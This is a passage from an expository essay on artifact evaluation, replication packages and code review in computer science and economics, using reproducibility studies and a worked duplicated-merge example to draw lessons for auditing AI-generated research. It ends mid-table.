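# Artifact evaluation and code review in human research, and what they teach about auditing AI-generated research

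## What rerunning a study's code can and cannot show

Artifact evaluation is the review of the code, data and other digital material behind a research paper. At computer science conferences, a committee does this, usually after the paper has been accepted, and a paper that passes carries a badge on its first page naming the check. In a related practice at economics and political science journals, authors deposit a replication package, which holds the data, the code and instructions for running it. At some of these journals, a data editor, who enforces the data and code policy, has someone rerun the package. Code review is different from both because a person reads the code and judges whether it does what it should.

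Artifact evaluation and code review check things that ordinary peer review does not. *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys* (D'Elia, Doudali et al., 2025), which covers a computer systems conference, notes that peer reviewers traditionally judge whether a paper's conclusions make sense and are not expected to check whether the data are real. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), a large project published in *Nature*, reports that reviewers in the social sciences rarely see the data and code and may not know about crucial coding decisions.

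### The gap between a paper and its code

Turning raw data into a printed table takes many small steps, such as loading files, dropping records, joining tables, recoding variables, choosing an estimator and setting its parameters. A methods section condenses these into a few paragraphs. The National Academies found in *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) that such a section is not enough for other researchers to repeat complex computations on large volumes of data.

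Buckheit and Donoho (1995), in *WaveLab and Reproducible Research*, passed on a remark by the geophysicist Jon Claerbout that an article about computational science is "merely advertising of the scholarship". In this view, the scholarship itself is the full software environment and the instructions that generated the figures. Buckheit and Donoho therefore released the code for every figure in their published articles on wavelets (a technique for analyzing signals), so that readers could see which algorithms they had used and how they had set the parameters.

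A paper can also describe a computation that the code does not perform. *SciCoQA* (2026), a benchmark for detecting such conflicts, sorts them into three types. The code may follow different logic from the text, contain a critical component that the text omits, or lack a step that the text describes. In one example of different logic, a paper reports L2 normalization but its code applies L1. Both methods rescale a list of numbers, but L1 divides by the sum of their absolute values and L2 by the square root of the sum of their squares, so the pair (3, 4) becomes roughly (0.43, 0.57) under L1 and (0.6, 0.8) under L2. These conflicts can arise without dishonesty, since one person may write the text and another the code, or an author may simplify a description for readability or change the code late and forget to update the manuscript. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (2026), which examines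 bioinformatics software, notes that researchers have reported similar mismatches in clinical research and software engineering.

AI scientist systems carry a study from idea through experiments to a written paper, and the text of such a paper is even weaker evidence of what was done than the text of a human one. A human paper usually has at least one author who watched the code run and can answer questions about it, but an AI-generated paper may have no such person, and its prose can be fluent whether or not the experiment went as described. An auditor then has to work from the code, the data and the execution log, which records what the system ran and what came out.

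### Reproducible, robust, replicable

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) defines an artifact as a digital object that researchers created for use in a study or that the experiment generated. Winter, Timperley and colleagues (2022) quote ACM's examples in *A Retrospective Study of One Decade of Artifact Evaluations*: software systems, scripts that run experiments, input datasets, raw data, and scripts that analyze results.

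The *Nature* project uses three terms for the outcomes of a check. A claim is computationally reproducible if other people can obtain its results from the original study's data and protocols, which in practice means that the same data and code give the numbers printed in the paper. A claim is robust if it survives other reasonable analytical decisions on the same data, such as using different control variables or excluding outliers. It is replicable if its results appear again in new data. The project took these terms from *A framework for evaluating reproducibility and replicability in economics* (Dreber and Johannesson, 2025), which distinguishes three kinds of reproducibility on the original data and two kinds of replicability on new data.

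A result can have one of these properties and lack the others. Suppose an analyst tries twenty versions of a regression and reports the one that gives the desired answer, a practice called specification search. The code for that version will rerun perfectly, so the result is computationally reproducible, but it may well disappear if someone changes a control variable. Conversely, if authors lose their code, no one can regenerate the original numbers, but a new survey may still find the same effect.

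The meanings of ACM's "Results Replicated" and "Results Reproduced" badges depend on the date. Under the society's first badge policy, announced in *Communications of the ACM*, "Replicated" meant that someone had obtained the main results with the authors' own artifacts, and "Reproduced" meant that someone had done so completely independently. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two definitions, on the advice of the National Information Standards Organization, to match usage in other sciences. Badges up to 14 May 2020 follow the old definitions, and ACM did not change the papers that already had them. So a "Replicated" badge from 2019 and a "Reproduced" badge from 2021 both mean that someone obtained the main results with the authors' artifacts.

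Even after the exchange, ACM's "replicated" does not quite match the *Nature* project's "replicable". ACM's term depends on whether an independent group built its own artifacts, while the *Nature* project's depends on whether the data are new. From here on, the three words have the *Nature* meanings except in badge names.

### Four questions about an artifact

Someone who receives an artifact can ask whether the material is available, whether it runs, whether it gives the numbers in the paper, and whether those numbers are right. Leek and Peng (2015), in *Reproducible research can still be wrong*, made a similar distinction between available data and code and a correct analysis, and warned that improving availability would not by itself make analyses correct.

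Availability is the easiest to check because nobody has to open the files. ACM's "Artifacts Available" badge requires a permanent, unchangeable and identifiable copy, but Winter and colleagues stress that it does not imply any evaluation of the contents. The standard for permanence is stricter than many authors expect. Under its *Data and Code Availability Policy*, the American Economic Association (AEA) does not accept Dropbox or a personal website as an archive, and it asks authors who keep their code on GitHub to deposit a proper archive made from it.

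To find out whether the material runs, an evaluator installs the software, follows the instructions and sees whether the programs finish. Conferences cover this with the "Functional" badge, which requires artifacts to be documented, consistent, complete and exercisable (an evaluator can run them), with some evidence that the authors verified them. How much the evaluator may help depends on policy. The *Nature* project's teams repaired broken file paths and installed missing packages themselves, and did not count such faults as failures of computational reproducibility, but a stricter checker could fail the same material.

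A program that finishes may still print numbers that differ from those in the paper, so the next step is to compare the output with the published results. The "Results Reproduced" badge covers this comparison at conferences. The AEA does it before acceptance, within reasonable limits of time and computing resources. An evaluator may have to judge how closely the results should match and which of them a claim depends on. The National Academies consider identical output a reasonable expectation in most cases but allow exceptions, such as when parallel processors average numbers with tiny differences in rounding. Measurements of speed vary more. D'Elia and colleagues point out that room temperature can affect a processor's clock speed, so two runs of one program on the same machine can differ slightly. An ordinary regression on a fixed dataset leaves almost no room for judgment, because its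 coefficients should agree to the last printed digit.

None of these checks shows whether the numbers are right. The National Academies observe that if the source code contains a mistake, a second researcher who runs the same code will get consistent but incorrect results. A coding error can be a plain mistake in the program or a mismatch between the program and the paper, and either can survive an exact rerun. The study's design can also be at fault. Leek and Peng list confounding from omitted variables, poor study design and missing data, all of which can be present even when the code does exactly what its author intended. Finding a coding error requires reading the code or rewriting the analysis from scratch and comparing the results, while finding a design fault requires knowledge of the subject.

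### A worked example: duplicated rows

In a hypothetical survey of 500 people, researchers estimate that a training program raises some outcome by 0.20, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample to another. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives the t-statistic, here 0.20 / 0.12 = 1.67. By the usual convention, an effect is statistically significant when t exceeds about 1.96, so this one is not.

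Suppose the authors also need each person's year of birth, which is in a second file. They have two exports of that file, one from spring and one from autumn, and both list all 500 people. The script stacks the exports and then merges them with the survey by personal identifier. A merge pairs every row in one table with every row in the other that has the same identifier. Each person therefore matches two birth records, so the merged table has 1,000 rows, with two identical rows for each person.

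| | Correct data | After the faulty merge |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 500 | 1,000 |
| Estimated effect | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Standard error | 0.12 | about 0.085 |
| t-statistic | 1.67 | 2.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.04 to 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.37 |

Duplicating every row leaves the estimate unchanged because the averages and relationships in the data stay the same. In the formula for a regression coefficient, (X′X)⁻¹X′y, the duplication doubles both X′X and X′y, and the two factors cancel. The standard error shrinks, however, because it is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rows, and the software treats the 1,000 rows as 1,000 independent people. Dividing 0.12 by √2 gives a new standard error of about 0.085. The estimate of 0.20 is now 2.36 times its unrounded standard error, which makes the result significant without any new information.

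Counting the same observation more than once is a well-known statistical mistake. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* describes how counting the same patient several times inflates the sample size and can lead to spurious significance. Sarracino and Mikucka (2017), in *Bias and efficiency loss in regression estimates due to duplicated observations*, explain that duplicate survey records can narrow confidence intervals and strengthen apparent relationships, but can also pull an estimate toward zero if they add random noise. When only some rows have copies, the estimate itself may shift. Large-scale duplication of observations was among the major coding errors that the *Nature* project's teams found in published work.

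Suppose the authors deposit everything: the survey, both exports and the script. An evaluator downloads the package, runs the script and gets the published effect of 0.20 and t-statistic of 2.36. The study is still wrong, even though it is computationally reproducible.

### Rerunning code and reading it

Rerunning a study's code means executing it, without substantive changes, on the authors' data and comparing the output with the paper. The evaluator needs the right software, enough computing time and access to the data, but does not need to understand the analysis. Reading the code means checking whether each step does what the paper describes and what a sound analysis requires. The reader must know both the programming language and the statistics, and doing this well takes longer than rerunning the code.

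Only reading the code would catch the duplicated rows. A careful reader would see that the script stacks two exports and merges on the identifier alone, and would ask how many birth records each person has. The reader may also notice that the script lacks a check, available in common statistical packages, that stops a merge when an identifier that should be unique appears twice. Comparing the row counts before and after the merge would show whether rows were duplicated. Having the data helps, because the same merge would be correct if the spring export covered one half of the sample and the autumn export the other.

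A robustness check might find the error, though mostly by luck. Adding control variables to the 1,000 rows leaves the standard error as small as before. Clustering the standard errors by person, which treats all rows from one person as a single unit, would bring it back to about 0.12, but an analyst who believes that each person has one row has no reason to try it. A replication with a fresh sample tests whether the effect exists, but a failed replication would not reveal the merge problem. Sometimes an attentive referee can spot the error from the paper alone, for example if the text mentions 500 respondents and a table reports 1,000 observations. Making such conflicts visible is one reason *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* recommends reporting sample sizes and degrees of freedom.

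Reading code can also miss errors that a rerun would catch. Suppose the authors discover the bad merge after submission, correct the script and deposit the corrected version, but forget to update the table. A reader will find nothing wrong with the code, but a rerun will give 1.67 where the paper has 2.36. Reading therefore cannot replace a rerun, although sometimes it is all that a journal can manage. Under the AEA Data Editor's *Guidance on testing replicability of code*, the staff run the code if they have the necessary data, software and computing power, or can get them in reasonable time; otherwise they only inspect it visually.

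How much a reader can find also depends on which stage of data processing the package starts from. Many packages contain a cleaned dataset without the raw files or the code that cleaned them. In the example, such a package would start with the 1,000-row table and omit the code for the faulty merge. The reader would have to inspect the data and count the distinct identifiers or, if the authors had removed those for privacy, notice that every row appeared twice. Two people rarely give the same answers to every question in a long survey, so 500 identical pairs would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

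## Artifact evaluation at computer science conferences

In 2008 SIGMOD became the first database conference to offer to check the experiments in submitted papers by running authors' programs on their own data. *The Repeatability Experiment of SIGMOD 2008*, by Manolescu, Afanasiev and colleagues, reports that authors accepted the offer for 288 of the 436 submissions. Among the 78 accepted papers, the committee repeated every experiment for 29, some for 14 and none for 10. For another 24, the committee received a reason for not taking part, such as intellectual property, and for the remaining one it received nothing.

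Many of the failures were mundane. Programs contained hidden file paths and database passwords that worked only on the authors' machines, and some scripts ran for days on invalid input produced by an earlier failed step. One author objected that a rerun would not reveal a mistake in a deterministic program. Manolescu and colleagues reply that they meant only to establish that the code gave similar results when someone else ran it, not to declare experiments right or wrong.

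Some researchers whose papers were rejected complained that they had packaged their code and heard nothing back. The SIGMOD 2009 organizers invited only accepted papers, mainly to reduce the workload, and set up an anonymous web channel where authors and reviewers could sort out small faults. Only 19 of 64 papers took part, probably because the organizers had barely publicized the check. Manolescu, Manegold and colleagues report in *Repeatability & Workability Evaluation of SIGMOD 2009* that the reviewers repeated all or most of the experiments in 17 of the 19.

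The software engineering conference ESEC/FSE ran the first process called "artifact evaluation" in 2011. Krishnamurthi's *Artifact Evaluation for Software Conferences* reports that a committee of 12 received artifacts for 14 of the 34 accepted papers and found 7 satisfactory. Some of the others had trivial faults, and one student had sent the wrong version. A few authors fixed their artifacts within a day or two, but the committee had already disbanded.

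Artifact evaluation spread to programming languages with the ECOOP conference in 2013 and to operating systems with SOSP in 2019. Meanwhile, ACM drew up a common set of badges.

### The criteria for each badge

ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, publishes criteria for all five badges that follow the current version of ACM's policy.

| Badge | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The artifact is in a public archive that has a plan for permanent access, under a permanent identifier. It does not have to run. |
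| Artifacts Evaluated – Functional | The artifact is documented, consistent, complete and exercisable, and includes appropriate evidence of verification and validation. |
| Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable | The artifact meets the Functional criterion, follows its community's standards closely, and has documentation and structure good enough to make reuse easier. |
| Results Validated – Reproduced | People other than the authors have obtained the main results in a subsequent study, using the authors' artifacts at least in part. |
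| Results Validated – Replicated | People other than the authors have obtained the main results in a subsequent study without using the authors' artifacts. |

The Functional criterion requires an artifact to be documented, consistent, complete and exercisable. A documented artifact has an inventory and enough description for someone to run it. An artifact is consistent if it is relevant to the paper and contributes significantly to the main results, and complete if it includes all relevant components as far as is reasonable. It is exercisable if evaluators can run its scripts and can open and manipulate its data.

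Both Results Validated badges require the new results to agree with the paper's within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment, and any differences must not change the main claims. Artifact evaluation cannot lead to a "Replicated" badge, because the evaluators use the authors' own material. ETAPS also advises committees to be careful with "Reproduced", since a "subsequent study" may be more than they can manage in a few weeks.

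Computer systems conferences usually award only the Available, Functional and Reproduced badges. Their shared website, sysartifacts, has a checklist for each. For example, an artifact that includes a container (a packaged copy of the software environment) must include a script that builds the container from scratch. For the Reproduced badge, authors must list the exact commands to run for each claim and document the scripts well enough for other researchers to see that they match the claims.

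### The procedure at EuroSys

EuroSys, a large computer systems conference, introduced artifact evaluation in 2021. The account by D'Elia and colleagues comes from ten of the people who chaired the process between 2021 and 2025. Participation is voluntary and starts only after the program committee, which reviews the papers, has accepted a paper at least conditionally. The sysartifacts *Call for Artifacts* for 2022 invited software, datasets, survey results and machine-checked proofs, but excluded proofs on paper because evaluators lack the time and often the expertise to review them.

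Authors submit the artifact with an appendix that follows a fixed template. The appendix describes the hardware and software the artifact needs, lists the main claims it supports, and explains which experiment tests each claim. In the 2022 EuroSys template, authors also estimate the working time and computing time for each experiment, and the sample entry is "1 human-hour + 3 compute-hour".

Three or four evaluators then receive the artifact and "kick the tires", checking early whether a full evaluation will be possible. The *evaluator guide* by Crooks, Pirelli and colleagues tells them to identify the paper's central claims, work out how the artifact relates to each, install it and run one simple experiment to the end. Evaluators should also decide at this stage what results they expect. If a file is missing, the authors still have time to supply it, and if an evaluator lacks the right processor,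 the chairs can reassign the review.

During the full evaluation, evaluators and authors exchange messages through the conference's submission system, which hides the evaluators' names but not the authors'. Authors see each review as soon as it is submitted, and until the deadline they may repair the artifact or the appendix to change the evaluator's mind. Crooks and colleagues ask evaluators to work around small problems, such as a missing software package, but to leave serious debugging to the authors. They also warn that "merely running the code is not enough". Evaluators should read enough of it to be confident that it does what the paper describes, but they are not expected to understand every line. An evaluator reading this way could easily miss an error like the duplicated rows in the earlier example.

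Finally, the evaluators each vote yes or no on every badge the authors requested, and they discuss the artifact until they agree. Authors whose artifacts pass must obtain a permanent identifier for them before the final version of the paper is due. D'Elia and colleagues saw several authors accidentally remove key scripts or data at this stage, while tidying up the artifact for the archive, and only thorough reviewers noticed.

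In the 2022 edition, 65 evaluators wrote 116 reviews and about 1,000 comments on 33 artifacts, or roughly 30 comments per artifact, according to the chairs' report (sysartifacts, 2022). Solal Pirelli, one of that year's chairs, writes in SIGOPS's *Artifact evaluation, present and future* that the evaluators found bugs that led to small changes in some papers' results but did not invalidate any claims. The claims may all have been sound, or the checks may have been too shallow to reveal a false one.

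Authors can repair an artifact during evaluation, so a badge reflects its final condition and is weak evidence of its condition when submitted. At ESEC/FSE in 2011, where authors could not resubmit, half of the artifacts failed. At EuroSys, between 80% and 98% of the applications for the Functional badge succeeded each year. The two conferences differ in field and standards, but repairs probably explain part of the gap.

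### Uptake at EuroSys

The yearly counts below come from the appendix to the study by D'Elia and colleagues. The totals are sums of those counts.

| Year | Accepted papers | Artifacts submitted | Available | Functional | Results Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 38 | 22 | 21 | 18 | 14 |
| 2022 | 45 | 33 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| 2023 | 54 | 32 | 31 | 24 | 8 |
| 2024 | 71 | 33 | 32 | 25 | 12 |
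| 2025 | 85 | 45 | 44 | 42 | 21 |
| Total | 293 | 165 | 161 | 136 | 75 |

On average, 58% of accepted papers went through artifact evaluation each year. The figure for all five years combined is 56%, because participation was lower in the later, larger editions. Some conferences have higher participation. According to USENIX (2022), 84% of the papers accepted at the systems conference OSDI in 2021 went through artifact evaluation.

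The EuroSys chairs give contradictory percentages for the Results Reproduced badge. Their introduction describes around 50% of accepted papers as reproducible, but 75 badges for 293 papers is only 26%. They also write that an average of 47% of participating papers applied for the badge, but by their counts this is about the share that received it. Dividing each year's badges by the success rate listed in the appendix gives roughly 110 applications in total. So about two-thirds of the participating papers applied for the badge, and about two-thirds of the applications succeeded.

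The worst year was 2023, when only 8 papers earned the Results Reproduced badge. The chairs blame overly long experiments, limited access to specialized hardware, and poor packaging. 12 papers had no artifact in 2022, and the chairs asked their authors why. They said they lacked time or were not allowed to share the hardware, code or data.

It is unclear how much a badge benefits authors. Childers and Chrysanthis, in *Artifact Evaluation*, compared papers from 2013 to 2016 and found that those that had passed evaluation had more citations on average. The pattern did not hold everywhere; at the OOPSLA conference in 2013, the other papers had more. Authors who release good software may also attract more citations with or without evaluation. López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*, cite a later study that found no general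 link between artifact evaluation and an article's visibility.

### Hours of work

Each EuroSys artifact received about three reviews, and the chairs generally gave each evaluator one to three artifacts. This required a committee of 64 people on average. In 2025 the committee had 98 members according to the chairs' main text, but 93 according to their appendix. Most evaluators are graduate students and other early-career researchers who nominate themselves, and few return for another year.

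The best measurement of reviewers' time comes from a survey by the chairs of SC21, a 2021 supercomputing conference. Reviewers reported spending an average of 13 hours per artifact, or 40 to 50 hours in total for about 3.5 artifacts each. Keahey, Richardson and colleagues (2025) cite the survey in *Report on Challenges of Practical Reproducibility for Systems and HPC Computer Science* and add an estimate from their workshop that one artifact can take longer to review than six papers. Organizers may expect much less. *For Reviewers*, the call for evaluators for ASPLOS 2027, lists a total of 10 to 15 hours for two or three artifacts, or about 5 hours each.

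If EuroSys reviews took as long as those at SC21, three reviews of one artifact would take nearly 40 hours in total, and reviewing the 45 artifacts of 2025 would have taken about 1,750 hours. This estimate is rough because the time varies widely with the experiment. At SIGMOD in 2008, some experiments ran for two or three hours in all and others for more than 20 days.

The evidence on how much work artifact evaluation creates for authors consists only of impressions. In *HotOS XIX Panel Report*, De Viti, Pirelli and Anand (2023) report that participants in a 2023 panel at HotOS, a workshop on operating systems, thought students "might spend months" preparing an artifact and learn little from it. But one author at SIGMOD in 2008 thought the work took almost no extra effort if researchers planned for it from the start. Both could be right, since much of the effort may go into cleaning up code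 that its authors never expected to share.

*Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (2026) describes the current model as increasingly unsustainable as submissions grow, and proposes AI agents as reviewers.

### Structural limits and proposed remedies

Evaluators at EuroSys check a list of claims that the authors draw up. D'Elia and colleagues write that most papers get their badges after evaluators have tested only some of the experiments, and ACM's definition of the Reproduced badge does not require a test of every major claim. Evaluators repeatedly asked authors why the artifact left out parts of the paper that seemed important. The chairs could do little because they did not know the papers well enough to judge. Readers who see the badge may not realize this. Some evaluators in 2022 complained that a yes-or-no badge gives the impression that every claim has passed.

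A paper's reviewers are best placed to choose the claims its artifact should support, but they have no regular contact with the artifact evaluators. D'Elia and colleagues therefore propose adding a field to the review form where paper reviewers would name these claims and the core results. EuroSys tried something similar in 2022, when the program committee summarized the main claims of some papers. Evaluators found the summaries useful but sometimes had trouble matching them to the authors' own lists of claims. In the longer term, the chairs want papers to include a section stating which results the artifact will support. If the artifact did not support those results, the paper's reviewers would decide whether to accept the paper anyway.

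Time is short because the whole evaluation has to fit between the acceptance notice and the deadline for the final version of the paper. The period from artifact submission to the badge decision fell from 47 days in 2022 to about 20 in 2025. The chairs suggest that authors start preparing their artifacts once a paper survives the first round of review. They concede that many of these papers will fail in the second round, which would waste some authors' work, much as happened at SIGMOD in 2008. The only lasting solution they see is to separate the evaluation deadline from the publication deadline completely, so that a paper could receive its badges after publication.

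Hardware problems are harder to fix, because some experiments need very new, powerful or unusual machines that sometimes only the authors have. Evaluators can log in remotely if the authors' institution allows it, but then they are judging the work on a system that the authors control. An extreme case was Enzian, a research computer from ETH Zurich whose hardware was the main contribution of the paper. The ASPLOS conference eventually arranged for evaluators to use it remotely, which took a lot of work on both sides. D'Elia and colleagues propose that conferences announce in advance which machines evaluators have, and require authors to make their artifacts run on these or provide access to others. Pirelli suggests that very large experiments should also come with a small version that anyone can run.

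Artifact evaluation chairs usually serve for one edition of a conference and pass on little of what they have learned, so the EuroSys chairs propose a permanent steering committee. The committee could also settle what the badges require, which now varies between conferences. For example, ACM's wording for the Functional badge calls for a complete artifact, but many conferences, including EuroSys, award it if a minimal example runs.

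The most far-reaching proposal is to make artifact evaluation count toward a paper's acceptance. D'Elia and colleagues would first make evaluation mandatory, exempting papers such as those from industry. Later, academic papers might need an available artifact, and then a functional one, to be accepted. They would not require the Reproduced badge, which they consider an unrealistic general standard.

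Treude, Poskitt and Hoda (2026), in *Rethinking Artifact Evaluation for Software Engineering in the Age of Generative AI*, also want artifacts to inform acceptance decisions. They argue that generative AI has made polished prose easy to produce, so good writing is now a weaker sign of rigorous work, while checking the code and data still takes expertise. To keep the total workload stable, reviewers would spend less time criticizing the writing. Treude and colleagues acknowledge that AI tools also make it easier to produce artifacts that look well organized but offer little evidence.

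Some older evidence suggests that paper reviewers would welcome the results of artifact evaluation. At the 2011 ESEC/FSE committee meeting, reviewers discussed 58 papers and voted on whether an artifact evaluation would have helped them decide. For 29 papers, every reviewer thought it would have answered important questions. Krishnamurthi cautions that having the organizers of artifact evaluation in the room may have inflated the votes.

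### Checking results or encouraging reuse

Researchers also disagree about what artifact evaluation is for. D'Elia and colleagues describe its goal as making science more trustworthy by ensuring that published results are accurate. Most participants in the HotOS panel thought it should instead ensure that other researchers can get the artifact and build on it. Many wondered whether conferences should drop the Reproduced badge.

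One of their reasons was that comparing results takes more time than a conference schedule allows, and inexperienced students often do the work. They also saw too little evidence of fraud in computer science to justify checking every paper, and thought a lighter check would be enough to deal with sloppiness. Some feared that the badges would discourage students from doing research that is hard to package, such as new hardware. De Viti and colleagues summarized a discussion among people who chose to speak at one workshop, so the report is weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks.

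*The goals of artifact evaluation* (neuromancer.sk), written by an evaluator with experience at several security conferences, argues that authors who spend their limited artifact time on matching the paper's numbers have less left for clean code and documentation. The evaluator saw artifacts pass every check even though their code was largely undocumented and would have been painful to reuse. Reviewers also have little chance of noticing a serious bug in the time available, and even less of noticing faked results.

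CHES, a conference on cryptographic hardware, dropped the Reproduced badge in 2025. The conference asks evaluators to imagine a new graduate student in 2030 whose supervisor wants the artifact to do something slightly different, and to give that student the best chance of success.

This case depends on people reusing artifacts, and *Crowdsourcing the State of the Art(ifacts)* (2021) casts doubt on whether artifact evaluation leads to much reuse. The EuroSys figures give this doubt some support. By March 2025, the median artifact from the 2022 edition had 12 downloads from the archive Zenodo, and the median from 2023 had 14. A few had many more, up to 189. Downloads are a crude measure of reuse, because many researchers get the code from GitHub instead and some downloads come from the evaluators. Download counts also don't show whether the artifacts would still run years later.

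The HotOS participants were content to leave the checking of results to future work. But later researchers are most likely to find an error when they try to build on an artifact, so many errors could go unnoticed if few people ever use most artifacts. An evaluator may be the only outsider who ever compares an artifact's output with the paper.

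## Later tests of artifacts that had passed or skipped evaluation

Evaluators award a badge around the time of publication, but most readers open the artifact later. Several research groups have tested published artifacts to see whether those with badges are easier to obtain and run. The baseline for their results is how often outsiders can build code that no committee has examined.

### Code without a committee

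The best-known baseline comes from Christian Collberg and Todd Proebsting at the University of Arizona. In 2012 they thought they could defeat a security analysis described in a conference paper, so they asked its authors for the prototype, but never got it. When they requested the authors' emails about the code under a public records law, the authors' university asked for $2,263.66 to do the search.

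The following year, Collberg, Proebsting and colleagues (2013) ran a larger test, *Measuring Reproducibility in Computer Systems Research*, on 613 recent papers from eight conferences and five journals. Of these, 515 relied on code and did not need special hardware. Student assistants looked for the code in the paper and on the web, and then emailed the authors. The group dropped 105 papers to avoid emailing anyone twice, which left 410. The students found code for 231 of these, and a student had 30 minutes to get each system working. The code compiled for 123 systems, and 102 of those also ran. The group therefore called 24.9% of the 410 papers reproducible, although nobody had compared any system's output with the results in its paper.

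Other researchers soon objected. Peter Bailis, in *Reproducing (un)reproducibility results*, got several of the failed systems to build with perhaps ten minutes' work each, and blamed many failures on software missing from the students' machines. Gaudet, in *reproducibility in cs*, doubted that giving an undergraduate half an hour to build the code was a good test. A group at Brown University then invited volunteers to recheck the classifications. The group's *Examining "Reproducibility in Computer Science"* lists 34 supposed failures that did build and only 2 that volunteers confirmed as failures. Three more papers should not have been in the study.

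These corrections do not show that nearly all the failures were mistakes. Volunteers chose which systems to recheck and probably picked ones they expected to work. Nobody re-examined 63 of the supposed failures, and another 14 were disputed but not rechecked. Volunteers also rechecked only one of the systems that the students had built, so builds wrongly recorded as successes could easily have gone unnoticed.

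Collberg and Proebsting's *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research* (2016), the final version of the study, covered 601 papers and allowed more time. If one student could not build a system within 30 minutes, another could try without a time limit, and the researchers then surveyed the papers' authors. The students built the code for 32.3% of the papers that remained after exclusions within 30 minutes, and for 48.3% with unlimited time. Adding systems that their authors said would build with reasonable effort raised the figure to 54.0%. The 30-minute figure is close to the 2013 build rate of 30% (123 of 410), so the extra time made a large difference. Most later studies give each artifact about an hour.

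Few of these papers could have gone through artifact evaluation, since most of the conferences introduced it later. Code that builds may also differ from the code that was run for the paper. Of the 177 authors who answered a question about this, 83.1% said their published code was identical to what they had run, apart from minor bug fixes. Another 4.5% could no longer supply the version they had run.

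### Links, citations and activity

Winter and colleagues compared papers with and without badges. They gathered 3,650 articles from 64 conference editions in software engineering and programming languages between 2011 and 2020, and automatically requested every artifact link they found. Among papers with an "Artifacts Available" badge, 0.4% had no working link, compared with 9.7% of papers that linked to an artifact but lacked the badge. The 0.4% was three papers, two of which the check had flagged by mistake.

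Evaluation seems to have contributed little to this gap. Among papers without the Available badge, 8.9% of those with evaluated artifacts had no working link, compared with 10.1% of the others. Hosting matters much more, and the Available badge requires a long-term archive. About 23% of links to institutional websites were dead, compared with 1% of links that used a permanent identifier such as a DOI. Age probably widens the gap too. ACM introduced the badge only in 2017, so links without it are older on average.

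Winter and colleagues found no general citation benefit from evaluation. Within each of 64 conference editions, they compared citations for four groups of papers: those with an evaluated artifact, those with only the Available badge, those with an artifact but no badge, and those with no artifact. The groups differed significantly in only 2 editions, both times among short papers, where papers with unbadged artifacts had more citations than papers with no artifact. Childers and Chrysanthis had earlier found higher average citations for evaluated papers. Splitting the data by edition leaves small groups, however, so the later test could have missed a modest benefit.

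Evaluated artifacts had more active repositories. In a comparison of 1,056 GitHub repositories, those for evaluated artifacts received more changes after publication, had been updated more recently, and had more stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again, than those for unevaluated artifacts. The differences were statistically significant but small. For any given number of stars, the share of repositories below it differed by at most 15 percentage points between the two groups. For the measures of development activity, the largest gap was 11 points.

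The evidence on reuse is mixed. Papers by unrelated authors linked to 48 evaluated artifacts and 40 unevaluated ones, but 138 papers linked to the unevaluated artifacts and only 61 to the evaluated ones. Links are also an imperfect sign of reuse, since an author may cite an artifact without running it.

### Machine learning papers at security conferences

Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, went further and ran the code. They examined 744 machine learning papers from 2013 to 2022 at four leading security conferences (USENIX Security, CCS, IEEE S&P and NDSS). Only 298, or 40%, had code the researchers could obtain. They allowed each artifact an hour of setup and debugging and up to ten hours of training, and they accepted a result within 5% of the published figure. The project took about eight person-years.

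The researchers got 44% of the artifacts to run, but only 20% gave the same results as the paper, or about 8% of all 744 papers. Many of the other artifacts that ran lacked files or parameters, or produced nothing to compare with the paper. One paper claimed a performance gain, but its code printed only "DONE!". Some artifacts may have failed because of the time limits, particularly those whose models needed weeks of training.

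Two papers cite this study for opposite conclusions about artifact evaluation. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, write that introducing evaluation committees brought no statistically significant improvement in the availability or functionality of artifacts. Rani and Rossow (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, write that the study shows evaluation improves reproducibility success rates.

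Neither description is accurate. The study's only formal test was of whether papers were more likely to come with code from 2020 onward than before. Olszewski and colleagues used a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the data between the two periods to see how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one. It did so 6.8% of the time (p = 0.068), so the result was not significant at the usual 5% threshold.

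This was a weak test of committees. USENIX Security introduced one in 2020, but the other three conferences had none during the years studied, so the later group includes many papers that no committee could have affected. The test also compared yearly proportions, and the later period had only three. With so little data, a result just short of significance is poor evidence that committees made no difference.

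The study did not formally test functionality. At USENIX Security, artifacts that authors had submitted for evaluation ran more often than the others, but there were too few for a statistical test. So Keita and Homan are right about availability, but they extend the null result to functionality, which the study did not test. Rani and Rossow present an informal observation at one conference as an established effect.

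Olszewski and colleagues also checked 19 artifacts from USENIX Security 2022 against their badges. They followed the authors' instructions and agreed with the committee on 15. Most of the disagreements came from changed or missing software packages, and from files that the committee could access but the public could not.

### Two security conferences with committees

*Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu et al., 2025), a follow-up by largely the same group, has better data on whether evaluated artifacts run. It covers 2,009 papers from 2013 to 2023 at four smaller conferences. ACSAC and WiSec introduced artifact evaluation committees in 2017, while AsiaCCS and EuroS&P had none and served as a comparison. The researchers found artifacts for 579 papers and got 35% of the artifacts to run.

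At ACSAC, evaluated artifacts ran more often than the others, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 7 to 54 percentage points. At WiSec the interval was −18 to 27 points, which is consistent with anything from moderate harm to substantial benefit. The researchers think the evaluation procedures explain the contrast. ACSAC's evaluators exchange messages for a month with authors, who can repair the artifact, while WiSec's committee tests a fixed submission.

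That explanation is plausible, but the two intervals overlap considerably. They imply that the advantage of evaluated artifacts was about 26 points larger at ACSAC than at WiSec, with an interval of roughly −7 to 59 points. Because that interval includes zero, the data do not establish that ACSAC's committee had a greater effect than WiSec's. WiSec also specializes in wireless and mobile security, where an artifact may need a particular phone or radio.

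The same study lists run rates by badge for the two conferences from 2017 to 2023. An artifact can have more than one badge.

| Status of the artifact | Ran | Did not run | Could not be tested within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
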